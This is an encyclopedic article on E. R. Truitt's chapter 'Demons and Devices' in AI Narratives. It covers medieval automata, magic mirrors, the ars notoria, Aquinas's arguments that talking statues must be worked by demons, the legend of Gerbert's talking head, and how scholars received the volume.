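# E. R. Truitt's "Demons and Devices": medieval ideas of artificial and augmented intelligence

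## The chapter, its author and the AI Narratives project

"Demons and Devices: Artificial and Augmented Intelligence before AI" is a book chapter by E. R. Truitt, a historian of medieval science and technology at the University of Pennsylvania. It is the second of sixteen chapters in *AI Narratives* (2020), a history of stories about intelligent machines that Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon edited for Oxford University Press. Truitt examines knowing objects, such as mechanical sentries and magic mirrors, in the literature of Latin Christendom, the parts of medieval Europe where Latin was the language of the Church and of learning. Some of these objects think for themselves, and others extend what their owners can know. Medieval writers often attributed the objects' powers to demons. They told these stories centuries before the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in 1955.

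Truitt argues that medieval people wanted much the same things from artificial intelligence as people want now, and that these wants have a lot to do with power. In both periods, she writes, people have wanted it "to spy, to police boundaries and populations, and to act as slaves". She then asks, "so what does that tell us about now?" Leah Henrickson (2020), who quotes the passage in a review of the volume, takes the chapter to be about early AIs as a means of preserving existing social hierarchies. Because Truitt's claim concerns desires more than engineering, it would hold even if nobody in the Middle Ages had come close to building a thinking machine, so long as medieval writers imagined such machines and gave them these jobs.

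### Truitt and *Medieval Robots*

Truitt had been writing for a decade before the chapter came out about automata, which are made objects that move or act by themselves, or seem to. Her profile at Women Also Know History, a directory of historians, lists a 2010 article on tomb automata in medieval romance and a 2012 article on the legendary talking head of the tenth-century scholar Gerbert of Aurillac. Her first book, *Medieval Robots: Mechanism, Magic, Nature, and Art* (2015), covers artificial people and animals from about 800 to 1450. Stefano Gulizia (2016), reviewing it, called it the first survey of its kind in English-language scholarship.

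For much of that period, automata reached Latin Christendom from abroad, as diplomatic gifts, as spoils of war and in travellers' reports. Gulizia's review describes at length the most famous of them, the Throne of Solomon in Constantinople, which rose into the air while artificial lions roared and birds chirped. Liudprand of Cremona, an Italian diplomat, saw it in 949. He made a show of not being astonished, having heard about it from earlier visitors, but he could explain the mechanism only by comparing it to a wine press. The Byzantine court's own handbook of ceremonies gave no technical explanation. The throne was meant to impress foreigners, and Latin visitors came away feeling that other people were richer and better at making things.

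That sense was accurate. In *Surveillance, Companionship, and Entertainment*, an essay for a general audience, Truitt traces the craft from the engineers of Alexandria, who were writing treatises on automata from around the third century BCE, to Baghdad, where scholars translated Greek handbooks into Arabic in the ninth century CE. Makers in the Islamic world then improved on the designs. Nobody in the Latin West could build comparable machines until the late thirteenth century, but such machines appear in Latin Christian stories well before that. An Old French version of the *Aeneid* from about 1160 has a golden archer guarding a tomb. In another twelfth-century poem, which Gulizia summarises, Charlemagne visits a palace in Constantinople that turns in the wind and throws his knights off their feet.

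The medieval material is useful to a historian of AI because the stories came before the machines. A French poet who described a golden archer in the 1160s had no such machine at home to copy. The poem records a wish, or a rumour about somewhere else, and either is good evidence of what people thought an intelligent object would be for.

Gulizia summarises the argument of *Medieval Robots* in three claims. Automata pointed medieval readers towards places beyond the Latin West. They were "liminal" objects, which drew attention to a boundary, such as the one between living and dead, by sitting on it. They also made it harder to separate the natural from the artificial. *Paleotechnic Machines in the Middle Ages*, a review in Origins, adds that Latin Christians accepted automata gradually. They associated automata with demons and with foreign courts, in lands full of what Truitt calls "clever,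 talented, devious people", and had to overcome both associations before automata became part of their own societies by the mid-fifteenth century.

Gulizia admired the book but had doubts about its evidence, and those doubts are also relevant to the later chapter. He thought Truitt relied too heavily on French literary texts, and suggested that some of her examples belong more to the history of ekphrasis, the set-piece literary description of an object, than to the history of automata. His main case is the *Roman de Troie*, a long French poem about Troy from about 1165, whose poet may have described a moving statue at length to display his skill, without having any view about machines. This is a fair objection to a book that also tries to explain how machines entered European life. It is a weaker objection to a thesis about what people imagined, but still a reason not to assume that every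 gilded statue expresses a deep fear or longing.

Since the book, Truitt has also advised a robot exhibition at London's Science Museum and policy conferences on robotics and AI. Her *Intelligent Artifice* (2026) introduces four essays in a social science journal on machine learning "from the Middle Ages to the Enlightenment". According to Truitt's abstract, the essays cover the old link between artificial intelligence and deception, AI's potential to liberate people, and the use of automata to test where humanity ends. The interest in liberation contrasts with her 2020 chapter, which is mostly about control.

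### The project and its 2018 report

Cave, Dihal and Dillon (2020) say in their acknowledgements that the volume containing the chapter grew out of the AI Narratives project. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, ran the project jointly with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The project took up questions from a public dialogue on machine learning that the Royal Society had recently held. The organisers thought that popular stories about AI had drifted away from the science, that too many of them were frightening, and that too narrow a range of people was writing them and appearing in them.

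Four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018 brought together more than 150 people, including computer scientists, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. Truitt, then at Bryn Mawr College, spoke at the first, on 16 May 2017, which was about the most common stories about intelligent machines and their origins. Eight of the twelve speakers that day later wrote for the 2020 volume. The second workshop covered lessons from the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. At the third, part of the Cambridge centre's annual conference in July 2017, participants compared myths about AI with the state of the technology. The fourth presented the findings to science communicators and artists.

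The Royal Society published the results in November 2018 as *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. The report concludes that the best-known English-language stories about AI contain too many humanoid bodies and swing between utopia and catastrophe. Inflated hopes can feed a bubble that damages public trust when it bursts. False fears can lead to bad regulation and pull attention away from less dramatic problems that already exist, such as bias in automated decisions. The Royal Society recommended a wider range of stories and storytellers rather than control over what stories people tell, which it thought neither possible nor desirable.

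The Royal Society's report has two paragraphs on the Middle Ages, with *Medieval Robots* as their source. The Royal Society writes that the Latin West lost the skill of making automata for perhaps a thousand years, "along with the hopes associated with them". The claim about lost skill matches Truitt's account, but the claim about lost hopes seems too strong. The golden archer of about 1160, a guard who never sleeps, is one such hope, and it is at least a century older than the first machines that anyone in the Latin West could have built to match it. Truitt's 23-page chapter had room to discuss these hopes.

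### What the editors count as AI, and why they study stories

The 2020 volume has two parts. "Antiquity to Modernity" has seven chapters arranged by era, from Homer to modernism, and "Modern and Contemporary" has nine arranged by theme, including slavery, immortality, cyberpunk and governance.

The book begins with Homer, so it needs a broad definition of AI. The editors define it as "any machine that is imagined as intelligent". This includes any machine that somebody took to be intelligent, whatever it can do, so a golden archer in a poem qualifies as easily as a chess computer. The term therefore covers objects that have nothing in common technically, though this matters less if the subject is how people imagined them.

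The editors study it because stories "form the backdrop against which AI systems are being developed", and against which people then interpret and judge them. They connect this to the "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard. It means a society's shared vision, kept stable by institutions, of a future that people think they ought to want and can reach through science and technology. An example from the Royal Society's report would be the promise, in 1954, of nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter".

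Cave, Dihal and Dillon argue that stories are a constituent part of any such imaginary. They also broaden the definition to include visions that only some people hold, visions that unsettle institutions, and the stories of people with little power. The broader definition covers stories of robot uprisings, which don't describe a desirable future but have shaped talk about AI at least as much as hopeful stories have.

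Jasanoff's original definition needs some loosening of another kind to cover medieval automata, because most stories about them are not set in the future. Gulizia notes that the French romances placed automata in the past, in Troy and the ancient world from which the nobility liked to claim descent. But the stories fit the rest of the definition rather well, since they are a ruling class's fantasies about an orderly court.

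### Between Homer and Albertus Magnus

Truitt's chapter comes between one on ancient Greece and one on a single medieval legend. In the first chapter, Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas examine the intelligent machines in Homer. These include the self-steering ships of the Phaeacians, a seafaring people in the *Odyssey*, and the golden handmaids of the god Hephaestus in the *Iliad*, which can speak and understand. Henrickson finds many of the examples weak, since Homer mostly just implies that the machines are intelligent. But she reports the chapter's clear conclusion that Homer's machines were already artificial slaves, ranking above a tool and below a human being.

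In Henrickson's reading, Truitt carries the argument about slaves into the Latin Middle Ages. In *Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal, and Sarah Dillon (eds.), AI Narratives*, a review for a Canadian journal, Matthew Allen Newland observes that the creators also change over the early chapters, from gods and legendary geniuses to wizards and finally scholars. A god can make a servant without anyone's permission, but a scholar's authority comes from education and social standing, which other people can question.

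The third chapter, by Minsoo Kang and Ben Halliburton, is about one such scholar, Albertus Magnus, a thirteenth-century friar and philosopher who, according to legend, made an artificial being. In *The automaton chronicles*, a short history for the journal *Nature*, Cave and Dihal (2018) describe rumours that he and the English friar Roger Bacon each had a bronze head that could answer any question. Truitt dates the Albertus stories to the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, after his death, and notes that in them ignorant people destroy the machine out of fear. Of the two medieval chapters, Truitt's surveys many objects and their purposes, while Kang and Halliburton's follows the legend of one.

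### How reviewers received the volume

Reviewers liked the book. The bookseller Abbey's (2024) reprints praise selected by the publisher, in which the historian Ronald Kline calls the book "path-breaking" and Sam Schirvar, in the history of science journal *Isis*, calls it a "rewarding trove". Samuel Baker, a literary scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed it in *Poetics Today* and named Truitt's chapter and Julie Park's, on eighteenth-century speaking machines, as the two standouts among those on the medieval and early modern periods.

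Henrickson also praised the volume, but she made two complaints that are relevant to this chapter. The first is that the contributors cite each other too little, so they repeat examples and leave readers to notice for themselves how little the themes change over the centuries. The machine as slave, for example, comes up in Homer, in Truitt, in Kevin LaGrandeur's chapter on the Renaissance and in Dihal's on modern fiction. Her second complaint is that the book mostly restates what people already accept, that intelligent machines in stories are superhuman or slaves or both, and depend on human control. That seems a little hard on Truitt, since few readers will have known that French poets were making this point in the 1160s, however familiar the point itself may be.

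The volume's largest limit is its editors' decision to restrict it to the "Anglophone West". The label is loose for a book that starts with Homer and medieval Latin Christendom, but it accurately describes the tradition that the book explains. Newland credits the book with a wide variety of global perspectives, which is hard to reconcile with the editors' own description.

Cave and Dihal later edited a second, broader collection, *Imagining AI* (2023). The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence presents it as the culmination of Global AI Narratives, a follow-up project that ran from 2018 to 2022 with funding from DeepMind, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust. The book's 25 chapters are organized by region instead of by period, and their subjects include the differences between Chinese and American visions of AI and the charge that digital technology is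 a new form of colonialism. Truitt's work already had a wider geographic range than that of most contributors to the first volume, since the history in *Medieval Robots* included Baghdad and Constantinople.

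## What counts as artificial or augmented intelligence before computers

The two kinds of intelligence in the title of Truitt's chapter can usually be distinguished by whether the object itself perceives and judges or lets a person know more. A statue that inspects strangers at a gate and decides who may pass is an artificial intelligence. A mirror that shows a king an army three weeks' march away augments his own intelligence, since he still has to work out what the army is doing there.

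Truitt gives a clear example of artificial intelligence from *Perceval*, a twelfth-century poem by Chrétien de Troyes. As Davidson describes it in *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans*, two machine sentries guard a knight's pavilion and bar anyone without noble blood. Noble blood isn't visible, so the sentries have to judge visitors as well as watch for them.

Truitt credits Homer's golden handmaids with perception, judgment and speech as well as movement. In *Frolicsome Engines*, the historian Jessica Riskin describes a device whose figures only move, a fountain for washing hands that al-Jazari, an engineer in the Islamic world, designed in the late twelfth century. Flowing water makes the figures offer the washer first a dish of perfumed soap powder and then a towel. They look attentive, but the water would set them off even if nobody were there. Riskin adds that siphons, which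 are common in such waterworks, tend to run in fits and starts, which creates an illusion of will.

A device can also seem to perceive because a person is hiding behind it. In the fifteenth century Philip the Good, Duke of Burgundy, filled a gallery at his castle of Hesdin with machines that soaked his guests, covered them with flour, beat them with sticks and insulted them. Truitt notes that the duke or his deputies watched unseen. The machines may well have seemed to guests to choose when to act, but any such choice was the duke's.

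An object can perceive and judge without having purposes of its own. Truitt writes that Homer's machines lack autonomy even if they are sentient, and the sentries in *Perceval* likewise enforce a standard that somebody else chose.

"Artificial" and "augmented" describe two things an object can do, and some objects do both. In an interview with Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, Truitt picks out a favourite among the golden figures at the Trojan court in the *Roman de Troie*. It watches everyone in the hall and uses secret hand signals to tell each person how to behave better. The figure does the judging, and the courtier learns something new. Haniford, in *Medieval Automata*, makes the similar point that all four of the court's statues have superhuman knowledge but collaborate with the people they watch. In the same way, a good human adviser has a mind and extends someone else's.

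### Mirrors that show and mirrors that judge

Magic mirrors seem at first to be purely augmentation. One of the grandest is in the *Letter of Prester John*, a twelfth-century forgery in the name of an immensely rich Christian king in the East. According to *Prester John's Mirror*, an online commentary on the letter, its writer adapted the idea from Persian literature. The mirror stands before the palace doors on top of a structure of stacked columns, and John can use it to see any distance in any direction. Twelve thousand soldiers guard it day and night. Although the mirror is famous as a defence, John only uses it to look for invaders, and his army deals with them.

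But this mirror also shows the future. A good enough telescope could show a distant army, though not one that hasn't set out yet. The knowledge of what is going to happen must therefore come from something other than John.

Chaucer's *Squire's Tale*, from the late fourteenth century, has a harder case. In the text on Harvard's Geoffrey Chaucer Website, a knight rides a brass horse into a king's hall during a feast, carrying a mirror. In Standard Ebooks' *The Squire's Tale*, the knight explains that the mirror shows when trouble will come to the king or his realm, and "who is your friend or foe". An ordinary magic mirror could show the king a courtier bowing, and he could still not know whether the man was a traitor. This mirror identifies the traitor, so it does some of the judging the king would otherwise do. Chaucer may mean only that it shows the traitor at work, just as it shows a lady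 her false lover's new love, but even then something has to choose which scene to show.

The horse raises the same difficulty. Its rider turns it back by twisting a pin, which makes it sound like a machine with a simple control. But it also carries a sleeping rider unharmed to wherever he wants to go, which seems to require perception.

A mirror that answered questions would go further, because answering a question requires understanding it. Medieval writers often had a demon do this. In that case the mirror is more like a telephone than an instrument of sight, and the intelligence belongs to the demon at the other end.

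### The ars notoria

The *ars notoria*, an anonymous work of ritual magic known from the thirteenth century on, was supposed to augment a person without a machine. It promised scholars rapid knowledge of university subjects. Lawrence-Mathers (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Ars Notoria and the Promise of Instant Knowledge*, describes the procedure. The user first sought the general gifts of memory, intelligence and eloquence by reciting prayers on eight fixed days of a lunar month. Each subject then had its own diagrams and texts. Grammar had three diagrams. For the first fourteen days, the user looked into one of them twelve times, read out its words twenty-four times and glanced at some grammar books. On the last two days of the month, the user looked into all three and recited the prayers thirty-seven times.

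Fifty-six manuscripts survive, so plenty of people thought the art was worth trying. One was John, a monk of Morigny in early fourteenth-century France, who could not afford the books and lectures he needed. He also used the art to teach his sister Latin. After a month of ritual, he had a vision of three figures who ordered him to continue for another eight days. He first took them for the Trinity. In later visions, arrogant figures demanded worship, and John gradually concluded that the beautiful prayers concealed invocations to demons.

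Thomas Aquinas, the most influential theologian of the thirteenth century, had condemned the *ars notoria*. He argued that its signs were neither ordinary words that people understand nor sacraments sent by God, so they were the kind of thing that draws people into pacts with demons. He also thought that the art didn't work.

The *ars notoria* is a case of augmented intelligence, since nothing in it is a made object that thinks, although the headline of Lawrence-Mathers's article uses the term "artificial intelligence" for all this. It is also a more thorough case than any mirror, because the student was supposed to keep his grammar after closing the book, whereas a king who loses his mirror loses its help. Users of the *ars notoria* hoped that angels were helping them, while critics feared that the helpers were demons.

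The *ars notoria* is best treated as a parallel to Truitt's material, not as part of her evidence. Lawrence-Mathers does not mention Truitt, and neither Henrickson nor Davidson mentions the *ars notoria* when describing Truitt's chapter.

Computers have not made the boundary between artificial and augmented intelligence any firmer. *An introduction to the history of AI* (2023), which opens a special issue of the journal *BJHS Themes*, reports that the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider sharply distinguished machines that collaborate with people from the fully intelligent machines he was certain would come. Official Soviet philosophy ruled out strong claims that machines might match human intelligence, so Soviet researchers came to see computers as "tools to think with" instead of "thinking machines", and they called this work AI. In the United States, much of the same work was called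 human–computer interaction. Soviet AI in the 1970s was therefore largely augmented intelligence, in the terms of Truitt's title.

### The charge of anachronism

A sceptic might say that none of these medieval objects has anything to do with AI. The argument goes like this:

1. The term "artificial intelligence" dates from the 1950s, and so does the concept behind it.
2. Historians should apply a term only where people had the concept behind it.
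3. Medieval writers did not have the concept of artificial intelligence.
4. So medieval stories about statues and mirrors are not about AI.

The first premise is right about the term "artificial intelligence". The linguist Emily Bender recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 grant proposal with three colleagues, for a summer project at Dartmouth College the following year. They conjectured that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

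The second premise is too strong. Historians write about medieval inflation without objection, although medieval people had no such concept. The danger is that a modern word will lead readers to attribute modern ideas to medieval people. Henrickson finds an example in the volume's chapter on Homer, which calls the Phaeacians' ships "programmed". She admits that the word is anachronistic but defends it because it helps to present the ships as tools under human control. That seems a little generous, since a program is a set of instructions and Homer doesn't mention any. Gulizia sees a related danger in trying to establish when automata went from representing living things to simulating them. A golden archer can represent an archer without anybody supposing that it reproduces an archer's thinking.

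Truitt can accept most of this, since she compares the wishes behind the objects, not their mechanisms. In her essay for general readers, she grants that the circumstances "differ widely" and promises divergences as well as continuities, though in her 2026 introduction she emphasizes "unexpected elements of continuity" more. Other scholars now also make comparisons that don't depend on how the devices worked. *The Black Box, Animated Idols, and Racialization* (2026) traces the "black box", a device whose workings are hidden from view, to the medieval Mediterranean, where Latin and Arabic writers often discussed technical opacity.

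The reply makes the comparison defensible but leaves much unproved. Two wishes can sound alike just because they are described vaguely. "Policing a boundary" describes a statue that keeps commoners out of a tent and software that checks passports, but it also describes what a guard dog does. A lord who wanted a tireless guard may have had no particular interest in artificial minds.

The resemblance also doesn't show that modern ideas descend from medieval ones. In their chapter *Artificial Intelligence*, Bory, Natale and Trudel (2021) count science fiction among the influences that a history of AI should cover. But the early fiction that Bender lists begins with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and people could want a reliable sentry without having read Chrétien. If medieval and modern people came to the same wish independently, the explanation would have to be something their societies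 share. Hierarchy is an obvious candidate, but that explanation would need separate evidence.

### Two views of what "AI" refers to now

Bender's main claim challenges both sides, because she denies that "AI" refers, or ever referred, to a coherent set of technologies. She says it was a marketing term from the start, adopted because McCarthy's group needed one name for programming languages, neural networks and several other projects, and wanted to distance itself from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. The label now covers systems that predict protein shapes, match photographs of faces, recommend products and generate text. Bender argues that this shared name makes separate, purpose-built systems look like one flexible learner. That argument has quickly become dated, since a single current model can translate, write software and prove theorems, but the label is still as broad as she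 says.

If she is right, the charge of anachronism is much weaker, because there is no definite modern concept that medieval writers lacked. But that also leaves Truitt with no definite concept to compare the sentries with. Bender warns that discussions of AI may be incoherent without a working definition, and that definitions based on human intelligence tend to fail. The editors' broad definition avoids the second problem better than most because it leaves the meaning of "intelligent" to whoever is imagining the machine, which is sensible when interpreting a poem but a poor way to evaluate software.

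Bender is more helpful to Truitt on why people see minds in objects. She argues that people understand language by imagining the mind behind it, even when there isn't one. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions. He was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Anyone who heard a mirror or a bronze head speak would presumably have imagined a mind behind the words too. In a medieval story they could be right, because the author could put a demon in the head.

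The historians behind the 2023 special issue agree that the technologies have little in common, but they look for a connection in how people use them. They reject the usual starting points, Alan Turing's work in 1950 and the Dartmouth summer of 1956, and place AI in a "Management Age" that runs from the 1500s, when the verb "manage" entered English, to the present. This longer history includes industry, colonial rule, and the counting and sorting of populations. One article in the issue connects research on biometrics in early twentieth-century India to Aadhaar, the country's national identity system, launched in 2010. Bender reaches a similar position, citing Ali Alkhatib's description of AI as a project to shift authority away from individuals and "towards centralized structures of power".

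This approach could supply the line of descent that Truitt's comparison lacks, because administrators pass on records, offices and techniques in a way that a poet's readers do not pass on wishes. But it starts about three centuries too late for *Perceval* and the *Roman de Troie*. Either the history of management has to begin earlier or, as seems more likely, the French poets were describing supervision that their rulers did not yet have the offices to carry out. The golden figure at the Trojan court continuously inspects everyone in a hall and corrects each person individually, which was well beyond any twelfth-century household.

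## Demons, stars and machinery as explanations of a thinking object

Anyone in the Middle Ages who believed a report of a talking statue had to decide whose mind was behind its speech. Craftsmanship might explain why a statue moved, but it could less easily explain why it answered a question correctly. Truitt, in *Medieval Robots*, finds that people variously credited automata to the genius of artisans, to mysterious cosmic forces and to demons. Demons were an obvious explanation when the device spoke or judged, because Christians already believed in many invisible minds that knew a great deal and had spoken to pagans through oracles for centuries.

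### How demons knew things

Augustine of Hippo, the North African bishop whose writings shaped most later Latin theology, explained demons' knowledge in *On the Divination of Demons*, a short tract from about 406 to 410 that Mattias Gassman translated in 2020. Some Christian laymen had asked him about a pagan oracle that correctly predicted the fall of the temple of Serapis in Alexandria. Christians regarded Serapis as a false god, which made it hard to explain how he could have known.

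Augustine replied that demons have three natural advantages. Their bodies of air give them far keener senses than flesh does and let them travel faster than any bird, and they live so long that they have seen much more than any human being. A demon can therefore watch something happen and announce it far away before a human messenger could arrive, so that its report is mistaken for prophecy. Demons also predict things they are about to do themselves, such as spreading disease by spoiling the air, and they read people's intentions from bodily signs too faint for humans to notice. In the case of Serapis, he argued, the demon knew what the Hebrew prophets had foretold and repeated it at the last minute to protect its reputation.

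Augustine thought none of this made demons worthy of worship, since nobody worships a hound for having a better nose than the hunter or an old sailor for forecasting a storm. He also compared demons with artisans and "contrivers", whose work in wood and metal can look divine to people who don't know the craft. This comparison puts demons and engineers on the same scale, since both use knowledge that the onlooker lacks. If so, the onlooker's astonishment is poor evidence of which one is responsible.

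Later theologians revised Augustine's account of demons' bodies. According to an essay from the US Social Science Research Council (SSRC), the twelfth-century theologian Peter Lombard said demons had bodies of thick, gloomy air, while Aquinas denied that they had bodies and attributed their marvels to knowledge of nature's hidden laws. The first two advantages Augustine attributed to demons depend on an airy body, so Aquinas could not simply adopt them, but he kept the conclusion that demons know more about nature than people do.

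### Aquinas on talking statues

Aquinas, in *Summa Contra Gentiles*, a work of the thirteenth century, argues against people who thought that magicians worked through the power of the stars alone. He takes the reports of magic more or less at face value, including statues that move and speak and voices that reveal where stolen goods have gone. His argument has these steps:

1. Speaking, reasoning and answering questions about hidden things require an intellect.
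2. The metal of a statue cannot have an intellect.
3. The stars cannot give it one.
4. The magician's own intellect does not produce the effect.
5. So some other intellect is at work.
6. That intellect helps people commit theft, adultery and murder, and it deceives them, so it is not a good one.

He concludes that the helper is a demon, though one that is evil by choice and not by nature.

The second premise comes from Aristotle's physics. A living thing has a "substantial form", which makes it the kind of thing it is, and nothing can gain a new substantial form without losing its old one. A sculptor who works copper changes only its shape, and it remains copper. Aquinas adds that anything moved by a life of its own must have sensation, and therefore touch, and that touch needs an organ with a balance of qualities that stone, wax and metal lack.

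For the third premise, he argues that the stars are bodies and bodies cannot cause understanding. He also draws on the belief, common at the time, that the stars could generate lower animals, such as frogs, from rotting matter. A statue that owed its life to the stars alone would be a lower animal, yet it answers questions, which lower animals cannot do. Frogs also appear without human help, whereas nobody has found a talking statue that no one made.

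The fourth premise depends on how the magician's words and drawn figures work. Expressing a thought does not by itself change the world, and a shape cannot push or heat anything. A figure can therefore work only as a sign that someone reads. Aquinas uses the same reasoning against the *ars notoria*. He points out that magicians themselves call their words invocations and commands, which makes sense only if somebody is listening.

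### Testing the argument against its rivals

Astral science, the study of the heavens and their influence, was a serious rival explanation because churchmen accepted much of it. Lawrence-Mathers (2024), in *Astrology*, shows that even Augustine approved of using the heavens to forecast weather and measure time. He condemned birth charts because their makers denied free will. Aquinas likewise allowed that the stars might give an object some power, but only to produce effects that bodies can produce. An image could perhaps warm or cool something, but it could not talk. He seems right about this even if the stars do influence objects, because it is hard to see how a planet's influence on a piece of bronze could contain the reply to a question that nobody had yet asked.

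Astrologers could, however, answer questions without a thinking statue. Lawrence-Mathers describes the Alchandrean texts, a Latin collection compiled from Arabic material in the late tenth century, almost certainly in Catalonia. The user wrote down the names of a client and the client's mother, looked up a number for each letter, added the numbers and divided the total by 28. The remainder gave one of the 28 lunar mansions, which are divisions of the moon's path. A total of 75, for instance, leaves 19, which gives the nineteenth mansion. With a diagram called the Sphere of Life and Death, the user could apply the same process to predict whether a sick person would recover.

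This is a problem for the first premise, because arithmetic gives a yes or no about a hidden matter, and the person doing the sum needs no insight into the illness. Aquinas could reply that a rule may produce answers but won't reliably produce true ones. That is a good reply, but his argument then depends on the statues' answers being accurate, and his only evidence for that is stories.

The second rival was natural magic, which used hidden properties of natural things. In *Magia y ciencia en la Baja Edad Media*, Giralt (2011) studies how leading thinkers between about 1230 and 1310 separated it from necromancy. Natural magic was lawful because the properties it used came from the stars, while necromancy was unlawful because it invoked spirits.

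In a letter to a knight, *De operationibus occultis naturae* (translated by J. B. McAllister in 1939), Aquinas offers a way to distinguish a substance's own powers from the work of an outside agent. Every magnet attracts iron, and rhubarb always purges the same bodily fluid, so these powers belong to the substances themselves. Magical images work only in some cases, which suggests that an outside agent is using them, as a carpenter uses a saw. By this test, speech is not a power of bronze itself, since most bronze heads never speak.

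The test works well for materials, but less well for machines. Aquinas says that a craftsman gives an object only "order, composition and shape", and that hidden powers cannot come from these. Yet a clock keeps time because of the order and shape of its parts. A lump of iron doesn't keep time, but another clock built to the same design does. Aquinas could say that the falling weight drives the clock and the wheels merely direct its motion. This is a fair account of a clock but a poor one of a computer, which can answer questions because of how its parts are arranged, although no single part could.

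Aquinas might then say that the intellect belongs to the engineers and that the computer is their instrument. This would preserve the first premise, but the other mind would be human, so nothing would follow about demons. He knew that clever artisans astonish people who can't see how their work is done. Yet he does not consider that a statue's voice might belong to a person hiding behind it, like the duke's men at Hesdin. A hidden speaker could not reveal the location of buried treasure, though, unless he already knew it.

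### Gerbert's head

Gerbert of Aurillac, Pope Sylvester II from 999 to 1003, was a mathematician who later became known in legend as a magician. *984* (Qandil and König, 2021) describes him as a man of apparently humble birth who went to Catalonia in 967 and studied mathematics there for about three years. In 984 he wrote to churchmen asking for a book on multiplication and division and another on the stars. People had trouble explaining how someone of his background had learned so much and risen so high, and by the late eleventh century his enemies attributed it to a pact with the devil.

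William of Malmesbury, an English monk of the early twelfth century, wrote the best-known version of the legend. In it, Gerbert runs away from his monastery to study with Muslims in Spain, steals a book of magic from his teacher and promises himself to the devil in return for an escape across the sea. Later he makes a talking head. The history blog post *Gerbert and a Tenth-Century Robot?* (Beach Combing, 2018) quotes the passage, in which Gerbert inspects the stars and casts the head when all the planets are about to begin their courses. The head speaks only when spoken to, and then gives a true answer, yes or no.

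Gerbert asked whether he would be pope, and the head said yes. He asked whether he would die before singing mass in Jerusalem, and it said no. He thought this meant he was safe as long as he avoided the Holy Land, so he put off repenting. But Rome had a church called Jerusalem, where the pope sang mass on three Sundays. Gerbert fell ill while preparing for one of these masses. He consulted the head again and realised that he was dying.

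The head's "no" was true only if "Jerusalem" meant the church. If it meant the city, the answer was false, because Gerbert died without going there. Either the head took the word in the wrong sense by accident, or whoever was answering noticed both senses and chose the one Gerbert had overlooked. Choosing it deliberately would take a good deal of cunning for a device that could say only two words.

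An older version of the story makes cunning more likely. Qandil and König report that Beno, an eleventh-century cardinal who wrote against a later pope, wrote that a demon told Gerbert he would die after celebrating mass in Jerusalem. In William's version, the riddle comes from the head instead. William blames Gerbert's career on the devil, but in the passage about the head he mentions only the stars and never says who is speaking.

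William doesn't mention machinery there either. Wilson (2022), retelling the story in the magazine *Natural History*, calls the head mechanical and says it came from Islamic Spain, but in William's version Gerbert casts it himself and it has no moving parts. William could have described a mechanism, since he credits Gerbert with a mechanical clock at Reims and with an organ in which heated water forced air through brass pipes. He seems to have thought of the organ and the head as different kinds of thing, though both were metal and both made sounds.

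In *Celestial Divination and Arabic Science in Twelfth-Century England*, Truitt (2012) treats the story as evidence about William's world more than Gerbert's. She argues that it shows how far Arabic science had entered English intellectual life by the early twelfth century and what people thought of this foreign learning. The details in the story support her. The head depends on correct astronomical timing, and William says that Gerbert surpassed Ptolemy with the astrolabe, an instrument for locating the stars, and surpassed "Alcandræus", the supposed author of the Alchandrean texts, in astronomy. Whether or not the head existed, an English monk could hardly have chosen these names without knowing something of the new learning.

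William is also more cautious than the plot suggests, admitting that readers may think the tale a fiction because ordinary people often accuse outstanding scholars of talking to the devil. But Gerbert's death persuades him. In his final illness the pope supposedly ordered his own body to be cut to pieces, and William can't see why an innocent man would do that.

### Whose mind, and whose fault?

Truitt's 2020 chapter treats the intelligence of both magic mirrors and mechanical sentries as demonic or otherwise preternatural, meaning beyond the ordinary course of nature but not miraculous. On this view, a demon could supply the judgment of a sentry that an artisan had built.

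On Aquinas's account, a device that a demon uses is not an artificial intelligence. A saw helps make a bed only because a carpenter moves it, and a demon uses a statue in the same way. The demon's mind is natural, since it is older than any statue and no human made it, and the statue is its artificial instrument. Aquinas's answer seems better for stories that name a demon. The broad definition in *AI Narratives* suits William's head, because a reader can imagine the head as intelligent without deciding who is speaking.

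The difference also affects Truitt's argument about artificial slaves, because demons make bad slaves, and an owner who believes he commands one may be wrong. Aquinas observes that magicians beg demons for help as if they were superiors, then order them about as inferiors once they appear. He takes the demons' willingness to go along with this as a sign of bad character.

Demons are also hard to trust because, as Augustine writes, they are often "deceived and deceiving". They make mistakes when God overrules their plans or when natural conditions change unexpectedly, and they lie because they enjoy it. A record of correct answers gives some assurance against mistakes but very little against lies, since a liar can tell the truth until there is a reason to lie. The head had been right about the papacy, which gave Gerbert a reason to believe it about Jerusalem.

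Augustine adds that when a prediction fails, demons shift the blame to the people who interpret their signs. Gerbert did misinterpret the answer, so he is partly to blame, and he is also responsible for consulting the head. According to *Demonic Phenomena*, a chapter on Augustine's demonology, Augustine gave demons power over bodies and appearances but not over human understanding and will. The dying Gerbert attempts a similar defence, insisting that "my mind never consented to that abominable oath" and offering up his limbs as the guilty part of him, but William is not convinced.

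### Demons in digital systems

Wiesenfeldt and Sinanan (2024), in *Diabolus in machina?*, apply medieval and early modern demonology to complex digital systems. They argue that people use these systems without controlling them and cannot easily tell the good "demons" from the evil ones, so trusting the systems amounts to faith that the demons are benevolent. They also argue that people cannot avoid attributing intentions to such systems, even though this may be misguided, and that demonology helps explain the consequences.

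The comparison describes an ordinary user's position rather well. Someone whose loan application is rejected by a bank's computer gets a yes-or-no answer from a source they can't question, much as Gerbert did. The comparison also doesn't require believing that software has a mind, because the argument is about what people do when they treat it as if it had one.

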